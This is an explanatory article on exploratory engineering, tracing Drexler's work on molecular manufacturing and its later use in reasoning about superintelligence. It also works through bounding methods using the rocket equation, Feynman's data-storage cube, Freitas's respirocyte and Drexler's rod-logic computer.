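# Exploratory engineering: from nanotechnology to the analysis of superintelligence

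## What exploratory engineering is and where it came from

Exploratory engineering means designing and analysing systems that nobody can yet build, using only well-tested physics, to learn what is possible. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler named it in the 1980s, while working out what machines of molecular size could do, and also called it theoretical applied science. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) later used the idea to reason about what AI systems could make or do if they were much more capable than any person.

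Drexler used the rocket to explain exploratory engineering, in a passage reprinted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*. In the early twentieth century, no workshop had the metalworking or the engineering experience to make a large space vehicle. But physicists understood rocket propulsion, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure fairly accurately. That was enough for those who studied the matter to be confident that a multistage chemical rocket could reach orbit.

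Scientists ask what is true, while ordinary engineers ask what we can build now. A list of Drexler's contrasts on Farnam Street shows how this changes what counts as success. When scientists have several plausible theories of the same thing, all but one must be wrong, but engineers benefit from having several workable designs. One failed prediction can overturn a theory with a long record behind it, while one working design can vindicate a concept after any number of failures. Exploratory engineers use settled scientific theory and the engineer's freedom to choose among designs to ask what someone with better tools could build. They can't build and test the result, so their confidence has to come chiefly from conservative design rules.

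Exploratory engineering resembles the first phase of an ordinary project, when engineers sketch a concept, but it produces knowledge about what is possible, not a product or a forecast. Drexler described his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". The economist Robin Hanson quoted the phrase in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias. He thought the physics in Drexler's work was very likely right but gave almost no information about how soon the technology would arrive. Hanson wrote that Drexler's basic conclusions would be equally consistent with reaching the technology after a few more centuries of steady growth or after millennia.

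### From space colonies to molecular machines

Drexler came to exploratory engineering through space travel. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the world's long-term problems, published *Limits to Growth*, and much public argument over the next decade was about scarcity. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill responded with detailed designs for human settlements in orbit. The historian McCray writes in *California Dreamin'* that Drexler worked as O'Neill's research assistant while an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and published on asteroid mining and solar sails between 1975 and 1982. McCray found that such enthusiasts asked whether a thing was possible, and seldom whether it was needed or would be profitable. He suggests "exploratory engineering" as perhaps the best name for what they did.

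By 1981 Drexler was thinking about much smaller objects. In *Molecular engineering*, a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler (1981) argued that the ability to design protein molecules would open a path to devices with every atom in a specified place. The physicist Richard Feynman had talked in 1959 about machines that build smaller machines, which in turn build still smaller ones. Drexler proposed to start at the molecular scale, with the machinery of living cells.

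Drexler's best example was the ribosome, the particle that makes proteins in every cell. It moves along a strand of RNA, on which each group of three chemical letters stands for one amino acid. Small carrier molecules bring the matching amino acids, and the ribosome joins them into a chain in the order the strand specifies. In a table comparing molecular systems with factory equipment, Drexler matched ribosomes and enzyme systems to production lines, and the genetic system to numerical control, in which instructions on a tape run the machines. He also pointed out that the ribosome's more than 50 protein parts assemble themselves, even in a test tube, so the first molecular machines could be put together without tools small enough to handle each part.

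Molecular manufacturing extends this to many other kinds of products. It means building things by using molecular machines to place molecules precisely. Its central operation is mechanosynthesis, chemical synthesis in which a machine holds a reactive molecule, brings it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and, if necessary, pushes. The molecule's position then determines which bond forms. In a chemist's flask, by contrast, molecules tumble about until some happen to collide in the right orientation and with enough energy to react. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey, compares the assembler, the device Drexler had in mind, to an industrial robot.

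Living cells show that part of this is possible. The physicist Richard Jones, a prominent critic of Drexler's later designs, agrees in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* on Soft Machines that cell biology is full of sophisticated machines at this scale. But a ribosome only strings amino acids together, and it does so in water at moderate temperatures. Drexler wanted protein machines to do something no cell does, which is to build a second generation of machines out of compact, strongly bonded solids. These machines could then work at low pressure or extreme temperature and handle far more reactive chemicals.

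The first step, designing a new protein, also faced an obstacle, because chemists in 1981 could not predict the shape into which a natural protein folds from its sequence of amino acids. Drexler argued that design was a different problem from prediction. Natural proteins only need to fold reliably enough for the cell, and evolution does not favour folds that chemists can predict. A designer, however, can use only the sequences that are easy to understand. There are some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences for a protein of 1,000 amino acids, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, about 10⁶⁰⁰ would be left. This calculation does not show how to find those sequences, and for that Drexler relied on known ways of stabilising a fold and on repeated attempts. Seven years later, in a short note on the paper, he reported that chemists had designed a small protein, alpha-4, from scratch while the prediction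 problem remained unsolved. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, against 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

For its later steps the paper depended on analogy, as Drexler acknowledged. He wrote that we accept without proof that someone could make a clock out of zirconium, because clocks and zirconium are both familiar. To deny his conclusion, a critic would have to hold that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that proteins cannot serve as parts of complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. He thought each position hard to defend, though the last seems the easiest, since his only arguments against it were the general record of organic chemistry and the precision that machines would add. He also addressed the objection that organisms would already use such machinery if it were possible and useful. He replied that by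 this reasoning bone should be a better structural material than graphite composite and the wheel should be useless, when in fact evolution reaches only what small steps can reach.

One remark in the paper anticipates most of what he later wrote about method. Enzymes, he said, "set only a lower bound" on what engineered protein systems could do. Any workable example gives a lower bound, because the best possible system must perform at least as well. He reasoned in the same way about computers. A cube 0.1 micrometres on a side holds about 10⁸ atoms, which he thought was surely enough to store a bit or perform a logic operation and pass signals to its neighbours. A cubic centimetre has room for 10¹⁵ such cubes, and a well-designed machine ought to do better.

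*Engines of Creation* (1986) brought these ideas to the general public. In it, Drexler described assemblers that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, "replicators" that could copy themselves, and machines that could repair cells. The book also covered artificial intelligence, because the ability to place atoms anywhere is of limited use until someone knows which arrangements are worth making, and Drexler expected machines to take over much of that design work. McCray judged these early writings enthusiastic but short on scientific detail. Drexler's account of the harm that swarms of runaway replicators might do, the "gray goo problem", did lasting damage. According to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, it put many scientists off taking the rest seriously. He later replaced the swarms in his proposals with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven.

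In spring 1988 Drexler taught a Stanford class called "nanotechnology and exploratory engineering", and the class notes grew into a doctoral thesis and then a book. MIT awarded the doctorate in 1991, through its Department of Architecture, for *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. Drexler's adviser was Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The book, *Nanosystems* (1992), starts with physics, including how far heat shakes a molecular part out of position and how much energy moving parts waste. It then covers bearings, gears, mechanical computers and whole manufacturing systems, and turns near the end to how they might be built starting from the chemistry of the day. Drexler's case no longer relied on a resemblance to living cells, because the book offered calculations that a critic could check one at a time. An appendix on "theoretical applied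 science" discusses the method itself, including the difference between upper and lower bounds. Nanotechnology Now describes the activity in that appendix as a bridge between science and engineering.

### How the idea reached writers on AI

The Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems* the best computer science book of 1992, although it is about molecules. Drexler's most willing readers were in computing. Nils Nilsson, a professor of computer science, had sponsored the Stanford class, and software entrepreneurs such as John Walker of Autodesk supported the work. Christine Peterson, who set up the Foresight Institute with Drexler in Palo Alto in 1986, told McCray that such people were used to controlling discrete things and loved the idea of doing with atoms what they did with bits.

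The Foresight Institute held conferences, awarded prizes and published newsletters, and it argued for molecular manufacturing as well as studying it. In *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, a reviewer for Foresight International, an Australian body concerned with futures research, saw a confusion of roles at the institute. The reviewer thought it was so busy establishing that the technology was feasible that it skipped the question of whether anyone needed it.

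*Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay by the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994), gives the clearest short account of the method from this circle. It addressed the concerns of the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s whose members hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology. Szabo began with a complaint they often heard, that people interested in nanotechnology only talk about it. He answered that the purpose is to find out what can and cannot be built, rather than to build anything.

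Szabo compared theoretical applied science with theoretical computer science. Theoretical computer scientists start from an abstract computer, the Turing machine, work out which problems are easy, hard or impossible for it, and leave building real computers to others. Theoretical applied science starts from mature physics instead. Szabo even called theoretical computer science a special case of it. Drexler had made a milder comparison in 1981, when he asked readers to take his proposals in the spirit of early work on what computers could do in theory. The comparison somewhat overstates how certain the engineers' results are, because a design for a molecular gear is only as reliable as its model of the molecules, whereas a theorem about Turing machines follows from definitions. Failing to find a workable design also does not prove that none exists.

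Szabo excluded wormholes from exploratory engineering because the physical theory behind them is too new. He also excluded breakthroughs in long-range weather forecasting, on the ground that meteorologists had no proven theory for it in the 1960s and still had none in 1994. Anyone who promises such a breakthrough is predicting a scientific discovery, whereas exploratory engineering uses known facts to design devices with generous margins. Drexler gave a somewhat different reason why weather is hard to predict, which is that nobody designed it to be predictable. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduced, he grouped it with crystals and the folding of membrane proteins as products of spontaneous processes, which lack the essential features of engineering design.

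Szabo gave two reasons for studying technologies that nobody can yet build. The first was political. Governments and campaigners rely on projections of 50 years or more, and he thought such projections worthless or worse if they ignore what known physics allows. He considered theories of climate and population much less certain than the physics behind molecular machines. He did not claim that nanotechnology would arrive, only that it belonged among the options. His second reason was personal, and he considered it peculiar to the Extropians. Someone deciding whether to pay for cryonics, the freezing of the body after death in the hope of later revival, has a strong interest in what repair technology could do after a couple of hundred years. He compared this decision to Pascal's wager.

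Interest in molecular machines continued to overlap with interest in thinking machines. When the Foresight Institute started its blog in May 2000, the first post announced a paper on how to write an AI that could understand and rewrite its own source code. In January 2010, the wiki of LessWrong, a site where many people argued about the dangers of advanced AI, had an entry titled *Exploratory engineering*. It cited Drexler and referred readers to "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI might improve itself at an accelerating rate. That same year the Foresight Institute held a conference on molecular manufacturing and general AI, and a 2014 paper brought the term "exploratory engineering" into AI research. Drexler's more recent research has also been about AI risk, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*.

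### Superintelligence and learned systems

Many of those arguments concern superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is hypothetical, as orbital rockets were in 1910, and that makes exploratory engineering tempting. But today's leading AI systems get their abilities from training on data or reward. Engineers choose the general structure of a network, the training material and a way of scoring the output. A program then adjusts billions of numbers in small steps to improve the score. No one decides what any particular number is for, and the makers often learn what the finished system can do by testing it. In *Nanosystems*, by contrast, Drexler chose the parts himself because he could calculate their behaviour.

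The remaining questions are what exploratory engineering can teach us about the machines, medicines or weapons a superintelligence might design, and what it can teach us about the mind itself, including how capable it could be and what it would do. The first question is familiar ground for the method, since a design that works under known physics works whoever thinks of it. On the second, a neural network on ordinary chips would pass Szabo's test, because the physics of chips is mature. Drexler's reason for setting weather apart is a harder problem, because training, like evolution, selects for what works, whether or not anyone can predict it.

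## How a bound is derived, step by step

Drexler collected the rules of exploratory engineering in Appendix A of *Nanosystems*, where he gave the method a narrow aim: "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". Chris Phoenix, the research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted the phrase in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* and thought the aim too modest for work that he regarded as a bridge between science and engineering. But the narrow aim is easier to defend, and the procedure for reaching it is the same for a rocket as for a molecular gear.

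### The question and the kind of bound

An analysis starts with a question that has a numerical answer and concerns a definite class of devices, such as "What share of its liftoff mass can a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen carry into orbit?" A calculation can answer this question, and a critic can check the calculation, whereas "Will space travel become practical?" is too broad to settle this way. The class must be definite because a bound applies only to the devices it covers. A bound on ordinary rockets, for example, does not apply to an engine that collects oxygen from the air on the way up.

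The engineer then chooses between a lower bound and an upper bound, which need quite different arguments. For a lower bound, one design is enough, as in Drexler's remark about enzymes. Let d be that design, and let u stand for everything about it that nobody knows exactly, such as the strength of a weld or the friction in a pump. The engineer cannot give the true value of u, but can describe a set U, the uncertainty set, wide enough to contain it. Write P(d, u) for the performance of d when the unknowns have the values u. The rule is then:

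If P(d, u) ≥ p for every u in U, the best achievable performance is at least p.

As long as the true value of u lies in U, d would reach at least p, so the best possible design must do at least as well. The calculation doesn't guarantee this if the true value lies outside U, or if the performance formula P leaves out something that would break the machine.

For q to be an upper bound, P(d, u) ≤ q must hold for every design in the class, including those nobody has thought of. No one can check such designs one by one, so the argument has to come from a law that covers them all, such as the conservation of energy. *Physical Limits of Computing* describes how abstract reasoning from fundamental physics, without reference to any particular technology, can lead to firm conclusions about computers, at least about upper bounds. Phoenix's cautionary example is Lord Kelvin, a great physicist who was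 wrong about heavier-than-air flight. He had no law that ruled out every possible wing, and birds showed that some wings work.

Critics also have to challenge the two kinds of bound differently. One device that does better than q refutes an upper bound. To challenge a lower bound, it isn't enough to build a poor device. The critic has to show that the design used to derive the bound would fall short of p for some value in U, and even then a different design may establish the same bound.

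### Staying inside known physics

Szabo's requirement of mature physics and simple designs has a stricter counterpart in Appendix A. In the passage that Phoenix reproduces, Drexler first rejects every device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual-motion machines that run on the heat of their surroundings. He then adds a tougher rule and rejects any proposal without adequate support, including every device that needs a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. The exploratory engineer therefore discards a fuel tank made of some future alloy, even though it may be possible. This rule excludes many devices that would work, but the remaining ones do not depend on new discoveries.

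Designers can keep the analysis simple by choosing what to analyse. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler (2013) says that with present tools they must choose between devices suited to laboratory work and devices suited to computer modelling. A designer who doesn't need to build the device soon can pick whatever is easiest to calculate. Drexler picked stiff solids with strong bonds. Small errors in the simulated forces hardly change how these solids behave, and the solids cannot flex into many shapes as a protein does, so the designer avoids some very delicate energy calculations. He acknowledged that they are also among the hardest structures to make.

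The models also need checking. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recommend running the software first on structures that chemists can already make. Comparing the results with measurements shows where the software is reliable. After that, it makes sense to apply it to structures that nobody can make.

### Worst values and margins

The engineer next replaces each unknown with its worst plausible value, such as the heaviest tank or the slowest exhaust. If performance only gets worse as the tank gets heavier, checking the heavy end of the range covers the whole range. For other quantities, the worst value may lie between the ends. A spinning shaft may run smoothly at low and high speeds but vibrate destructively at a speed in between, so the designer has to examine every speed in the set. This is why the formal rule covers "every u in U" and not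 just the two ends.

A design margin is the gap between what the design needs and what the physics allows. Engineers add it on top of the worst values to absorb errors they did not think to list. In Drexler's list of contrasts in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, scientists want precise predictions, which are brittle, and engineers want a robust margin of safety. The margin needed depends on how quickly things go wrong without it. For example, heat can knock a part of a molecular machine over the energy barrier that holds it in place. Drexler asked for barriers typically above 50 kT, where kT is the natural unit of heat energy for a single molecule. The chance of crossing the barrier falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so an extra 10 kT makes a crossing about 22,000 times less likely.

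Worst-case assumptions can make a good design look bad. KUST Review describes a design framework that gives each part a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, instead of one fixed figure. When researchers tried it on drones, one battery arrangement looked poor under worst-case assumptions but performed very well on average, so a designer who looked only at the worst case might have rejected it. That would be a loss for a drone maker. It matters less to an exploratory engineer, because a lower bound that is too low is still true, though less interesting.

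### Inviting others to find mistakes

Exploratory engineers cannot test the finished device, so they need other people to check their reasoning, and this requires a specific design. Merkle listed fourteen details that any serious proposal for a molecular assembler should give, including the kind of computer, the chemical reactions at the working tip, the power supply and the barrier between the device and its surroundings. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the list. Freitas and Merkle also want designers to state their assumptions and trade-offs openly, so that readers can compare them with their own understanding of what is possible.

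A design can still leave out many details without undermining confidence in the result, a point Drexler's appendix covers under the heading "Confidence despite reduced detail". For example, a rocket engineer who allows enough weight for any reasonable pump does not have to draw the pump. But the design must include every detail on which the result depends.

Phoenix also proposed a rule for critics: scientists should look for specific errors, and if they find none, they should say "I don't know" and let engineers try the idea. He was defending molecular manufacturing against scientists who, he thought, had dismissed it with guesses and generalities. His demand for specifics is fair, but the rule can shift the burden of proof too far. A lower bound is a claim about every value in the uncertainty set, so its defenders have to show that the set is wide enough. A critic who points to a force that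 the model omits has made a specific objection, even if nobody can yet calculate its size. And a lack of known errors means little unless competent people have looked hard for them. If a design depends on 100 separate calculations, each with a 1 per cent chance of a hidden and fatal mistake, the chance that all of them are sound is about 37 per cent.

### A rocket, bounded from both sides

Drexler's model for the method was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903. In a passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, Drexler credits him with using exploratory engineering to show that rockets could take people beyond the Earth.

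A rocket moves by throwing mass backwards. When it expels a small mass dm at speed vₑ relative to itself, the conservation of momentum gives the remaining mass m a gain in speed of vₑ dm/m. Adding up these gains, as the mass falls from m₀ with full tanks to m₁ with empty ones, gives Tsiolkovsky's equation:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the total change in speed and ln is the natural logarithm. The mass ratio a rocket needs is therefore m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ). Reaching a low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km/s. Orbital speed accounts for roughly 7.8 km/s of this, and gravity and air drag during the climb account for the rest.

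Energy conservation sets the upper bound on the exhaust velocity, vₑ. Burning a kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen in the right proportions releases about 13.4 million joules. If all of that became motion, ½vₑ² would equal 13.4 million, which makes vₑ about 5.2 km/s. No nozzle or pump can exceed this speed, provided that the water leaves as steam and each kilogram carries only the energy of its own burning. If the steam condensed inside the nozzle, it would release more heat and raise the limit to about 5.6 km/s, so a bound meant to cover every conceivable nozzle should use the higher number.

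Good engines reach about 4.4 km/s in a vacuum, with some of the energy lost as heat in the exhaust. Gunpowder releases only about 3 million joules per kilogram, which limits its exhaust speed to about 2.45 km/s. Much of it also burns to solid particles that cannot expand and push, so even 1 km/s is a generous estimate for a traditional powder rocket.

| Propellant | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio for 9.4 km/s | Share of liftoff mass left at the end |
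|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen, energy cap | 5.2 | 6.1 | 16% |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, attainable | 4.4 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Gunpowder, energy cap | 2.45 | 46 | 2% |
| Gunpowder, traditional rocket | 1.0 | 12,000 | 0.008% |

A traditional powder rocket would need a liftoff mass of at least 12,000 tonnes, not counting its casings, to put one tonne into orbit. That makes it hopeless in practice, but it does not set an upper bound on gunpowder, because someone might design a better rocket than the existing ones. The energy cap applies to every design, but it allows up to 2 per cent of the liftoff mass to reach orbit, so it does not rule out gunpowder either.

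It is easy to derive a false upper bound here by assuming that all the propellant must reach orbit. On that assumption, hydrogen and oxygen could not lift even themselves, because an object in low orbit has about 30 million joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, more than twice what a kilogram of the propellant releases. Energy conservation holds and the arithmetic is correct, but a rocket leaves most of its propellant behind, so a small part of the mass can end up with more energy per kilogram than the fuel supplied.

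The lower bound needs an actual design. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, everything other than propellant, including tanks, engines and cargo, has to fit into 12 per cent of the liftoff mass. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* says that spacecraft "can barely reach orbit with both a safety margin and a cargo", and they have to drop boosters and tanks on the way. The design therefore has two stages, and every number in it is pessimistic. The exhaust speed is 4.0 km/s, because engines perform worse in dense air. The requirement rises from 9.4 to 10 km/s as a margin. An empty stage is assumed to weigh 15 per cent as much as a full one, although 10 per cent would be a reasonable guess.

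Each stage must then supply 5 km/s, which takes a mass ratio of e^(5/4), or about 3.5. Propellant makes up 71 per cent of the mass at ignition and the empty stage another 13 per cent, which leaves 16 per cent for what the stage carries. The first stage carries the second, and the second carries the cargo, so the cargo is 16 per cent of 16 per cent, or about 2.6 per cent of the liftoff mass. A rocket of 1,000 tonnes would put 26 tonnes into orbit. With the same pessimistic figures, a single-stage rocket cannot reach orbit, because its propellant and empty weight would add up to 108 per cent of its total mass.

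So the best possible hydrogen rocket can carry between 2.6 and 16 per cent of its liftoff mass into orbit, or up to 19 per cent if the energy from condensing steam is included. The same two-stage calculation with the most likely figures (4.4 km/s, 9.4 km/s and 10 per cent) gives about 7 per cent, so the pessimistic assumptions behind the lower bound reduce the cargo by nearly two-thirds. That pessimism seems justified. The Delta IV Heavy, an American launcher that burned hydrogen and oxygen in every stage, could put about 4 per cent of its liftoff mass into low orbit, well below the best guess and safely above the lower bound.

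### Why many alternatives help

An engineer can calculate how much having several designs improves the odds of success. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports an example in which Drexler imagined a machine with five essential subsystems, such as a motor and a vacuum pump. Each subsystem had ten independent options, and each option had an even chance of working. The probability that all ten options for a given subsystem fail is about 0.001, so the probability that some combination works for the whole machine is 0.995.

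In general, suppose a machine needs n parts, and that for each part there are k independent candidates, each with probability p of working. All k candidates for one part fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Every part needs a working candidate, so the chance for the whole machine is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each candidate design for a part has only a 0.3 chance of working. With one candidate per part, the machine succeeds with probability 0.000006, or about one in 170,000. Five candidates per part raise this probability to 0.16, ten to 0.75 and twenty to 0.99. A critic who finds a fatal flaw in one design may therefore be right about that design but have done little to show that no such machine can work.

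The formula gives the chance that a working combination exists, but not how hard it is to find. Ten parts with ten candidates each make ten billion possible machines, of which about 59,000 would work on average. Engineers who can test each part separately need at most 100 tests, but those who can only test complete machines would face about 170,000 failures for each success. This is a good reason to follow Freitas and Merkle's advice to build in modules, avoid clever parts that solve several problems at once, and prefer design choices with many workable neighbours.

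The calculation also depends heavily on the candidates being independent. Ten tank designs in the same aluminium alloy may all fail if the handbook overstates the alloy's strength. Suppose that each candidate still has a 0.3 chance of working, but that each part now has a 0.2 chance of a shared fault that spoils all ten of its candidates. The machine's chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.10. Adding more candidates barely helps, because the chance that none of the ten parts has a shared fault is only about 11 per cent. If a single fault would instead spoil every part of the machine at once, the chance of success falls only to 0.73, because there is one possible shared fault instead of ten. Even then, no number of alternatives can raise the chance above 0.8.

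Freitas and Merkle offer a partial answer for their own subject. If one reaction for making stiff hydrocarbons fails, there are others, and if they all fail, there are other stiff materials and other elements to try. That protects the argument against a surprise in carbon chemistry, but not against a problem with guiding reactive molecules by machine, which every alternative requires. The formula also assumes that any working candidate for one part will fit any working candidate for another, which may not be true. For example, a good motor is useless if it leaks gas that the vacuum pump cannot remove.

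### Working, a path and a date

Exploratory engineering directly supports only the claim that a device would work if someone built it. People who discuss future technology often confuse this claim with two others: that some path leads from today's tools to building the device, and that someone will build it by a given date.

Old inventions show how far apart the three can be. Foresight Institute's *Paths Pioneers and Progress* cites Leonardo da Vinci's chain drives and ball bearings and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer as designs that were workable in theory but needed parts machined more precisely than the workshops of the day could manage. Money and quarrels probably stopped Babbage as much as machining did. London's Science Museum later built one of his simpler calculating engines from his drawings, to a precision that Victorian workshops could have reached, and it worked.

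*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* distinguishes several senses in which a design that would work can be buildable. In the broadest sense, the device breaks no known physical law and someone with the right tools could make it. In a narrower sense, foreseeable extensions of current technology would be enough to make it. In the narrowest, a laboratory could make it now. Freitas and Merkle think a feasibility study should aim for designs that are buildable in the second sense, because they give toolmakers a definite goal.

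An engineer can look for a path to a target machine by working backwards, a method called backward chaining. The engineer asks what simpler machine could make the target, then what could make that simpler machine, and so on until reaching something that already exists. Drexler did this in the last chapter of *Nanosystems*, working back in numbered stages to systems that operate in liquid. Every link in the chain is a design that nobody has built, so each needs its own lower bound and alternatives. The risk of failure compounds across ten doubtful links just as it does across ten doubtful parts in a machine. If one link has no good candidate, the target may still be a sound design, but nobody has shown how to reach it.

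A development path can also be possible but commercially unattractive. Szabo borrowed the idea of a "product desert" from his fellow Extropian Tim May. It is a stretch of development that yields little anyone would want to buy. He tried to map these stretches with "exploratory business plans", rough costings for ventures such as mining comets or digging for gold on Mars. The plans rest on guesses about economic trends and future technology, so they are much less certain than the physics.

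Hanson's objection on Overcoming Bias is right about dates. Dates depend on money, labour and experimental results, none of which appear in a calculation of what a device could do. Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation in 1903, and it would have been just as correct if the first satellite had reached orbit a century later than it did in 1957.

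## Worked calculations from nanotechnology, and one that failed as a bound

Engineers eventually built the hydrogen rocket, so readers can compare its calculated lower bound with real launchers. Most devices in the nanotechnology literature still exist only on paper, so readers have to judge those calculations by their inputs, and above all by whether each guess is conservative.

### All the world's books in a speck of dust

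In his 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", Feynman asked how small a space could hold the text of every book in the world. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes his answer. Feynman put the text at 10¹⁵ bits, allowed 100 atoms for each bit, and concluded that it would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, about the size of the smallest speck of dust the eye can make out.

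The cube is 0.127 millimetres wide, so its volume is about 2 × 10⁻¹² cubic metres. Copper has 8.5 × 10²⁸ atoms per cubic metre, so a copper cube of that size contains 1.7 × 10¹⁷ atoms, more than the 10¹⁷ required to store the books. A gold cube would also be enough, with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ atoms, but a lead cube would have to be slightly larger because lead atoms are further apart. The number of books is the least certain input, but it has little effect on the result because the cube's width grows only with the cube root of the number of bits. Ten times as much text would require a cube 0.27 millimetres wide.

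The calculation depends only on the size of atoms and on their staying in place in a cold solid. Feynman supported his margin with an existence proof, a working example that shows a thing is possible. He pointed out that DNA stores genetic information at about 50 atoms per bit, half his allowance. The figure is closer to 33, because a pair of DNA letters has about 65 atoms and can take four forms, which makes two bits. Packed dry, DNA could hold all 10¹⁵ bits in about a sixth of Feynman's cube.

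Feynman's estimate leaves out the space taken up by the machinery that writes, finds and reads each bit. A cell, for example, needs water and many enzymes to read its DNA. His figure is therefore a lower bound on how densely matter can hold information, but a usable memory will be less dense than he estimated.

Today's memory cards still store data far less densely than Feynman's cube would. A two-terabyte microSD card holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the books would fill about 60 cards. The card measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, so it stores about 10¹¹ bits per cubic millimetre. Feynman's cube would store 5 × 10¹⁷, about five million times as many. Much of the card is plastic and supporting silicon, but even the thin layers that contain the memory cells store data a few hundred thousand times less densely than the cube would.

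If Anyone Builds It makes the gap look much smaller. It says the storage element of such a card is 0.6 millimetres per side and that Feynman came within three orders of magnitude of what engineers achieved. But a cube that size has about 100 times the volume of Feynman's and holds 1/57 as many bits, so its density would still be about 6,000 times lower. The size also looks wrong, since flash memory would have to be about 40 times denser than it is to fit two terabytes into so small a cube.

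None of this counts against Feynman's bound, because it was not a forecast. Card makers want memory that is cheap and quick to read and write, so they have had little reason to spend 67 years pursuing density alone.

### An artificial red blood cell

In 1998 Freitas published a design for a mechanical red blood cell, which he called a respirocyte. Natural red cells carry oxygen and carbon dioxide, and they help to stop the blood from becoming too acidic. Freitas calculated that respirocytes could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same total volume of red cells.

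The device is a sphere one micrometre wide, built from about 18 billion atoms. Most of it consists of tanks with diamond-like walls. Pumps powered by glucose from the blood load and unload the gases, sensors measure the surroundings, and a doctor can send new instructions to a small onboard computer using sound signals.

Pressure p inside a thin-walled sphere of radius r and wall thickness t puts the wall under a stress σ = pr/2t. Packed as tightly as in diamond, 18 billion carbon atoms would fill about a fifth of the sphere, or form an outer wall 35 nanometres thick. If the wall can bear 50 billion pascals, about half the theoretical strength of flawless diamond, the sphere would burst at roughly 75,000 atmospheres. A somewhat thicker or stronger wall would raise that to 100,000. The pumps, computer and inner partitions need atoms too, but even if they took nine-tenths of them, the remaining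 wall would hold about 6,500 atmospheres, while Freitas's design fills the tanks to only 1,000.

This large margin reduces the tank's oxygen capacity only slightly. At moderate pressures, doubling the pressure nearly doubles the amount of gas in a tank, but near 1,000 atmospheres the molecules begin to crowd one another. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas's textbook, the gains in storage are small between 1,000 and 10,000 atmospheres and negligible above 100,000. Filling the tank to its pressure limit would greatly increase the risk of bursting and add little oxygen.

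Crowding also makes the ideal gas law unsafe here, because it treats molecules as points that ignore each other. At 1,000 atmospheres, the pressures it gives are off by about 50 per cent. It predicts about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ oxygen molecules per cubic micrometre of tank, while the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of molecules and their attraction, gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁰. A fully loaded red cell carries about 1.2 × 10⁷ in the same volume, so pure compressed oxygen holds about 1,000 times as much. To reach a factor of 236, oxygen has to fill less than a quarter of the sphere, which leaves the rest for carbon dioxide and machinery.

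Pumping would also need only about 5 per cent of the energy that the oxygen makes available, before any losses to friction. Raising an oxygen molecule from its pressure in the lungs to 1,000 atmospheres takes at least 9 kT, and the body releases about 185 kT when it burns glucose with that molecule.

Freitas's calculation leaves out the harder problems. Nobody can manufacture the device, as he acknowledged when he published it. The figure of 236 also doesn't account for how the immune system would treat trillions of diamond-like particles, or whether they would be toxic. His large margin is on pressure, so it protects against a mistake about the strength of the wall but not about the body. A doctor could not use the figure as a lower bound on the benefit to a patient, because a carrier that the body attacked within an hour might do more harm than good even if it held 236 times the oxygen.

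### A computer made of sliding rods

Drexler's computer design in *Nanosystems* uses solid rods that slide in channels. A rod's position represents a 0 or a 1. Each rod has small knobs, and where two rods cross, a knob on the first can block a knob on the second, so the second rod can move only if the first is in the right position. This makes a logic gate, and Drexler combined such gates into registers and a complete processor with its own clock, power supply and cooling.

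The rod computer was meant to set a lower bound on how well a computer with molecular parts could perform, so ease of analysis mattered more than speed. Electrons are far lighter than rods and respond much faster, but when confined to a few nanometres they leak through barriers and spread out in ways that are hard to calculate. A stiff rod obeys nearly the same mechanics as a piston. Notes by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015) on a conversation with Drexler describe *Engines of Creation* as holding to a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*. The earlier book tried to mark the boundary between what would probably prove possible and what would not, whereas the rod computer only had to work.

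A calculation with round numbers (not Drexler's own) shows why the choice of rods makes the result robust. The example uses a diamond rod 100 nanometres long and one square nanometre in cross-section, which moves one nanometre in a tenth of a billionth of a second. A push travels along diamond at about 17 kilometres per second, so it reaches the far end in about 6 trillionths of a second and the rod moves almost as a single rigid piece. At its fastest, the rod travels at about 16 metres per second and has about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, or 10 kT. Even if the machine wasted all of this energy at every stroke, it would produce roughly a thousand times less heat per operation than present transistors. Drexler's much more detailed treatment dealt separately with the heat from rods that move, the heat from rods that meet a blocked path, and how often thermal motion causes errors.

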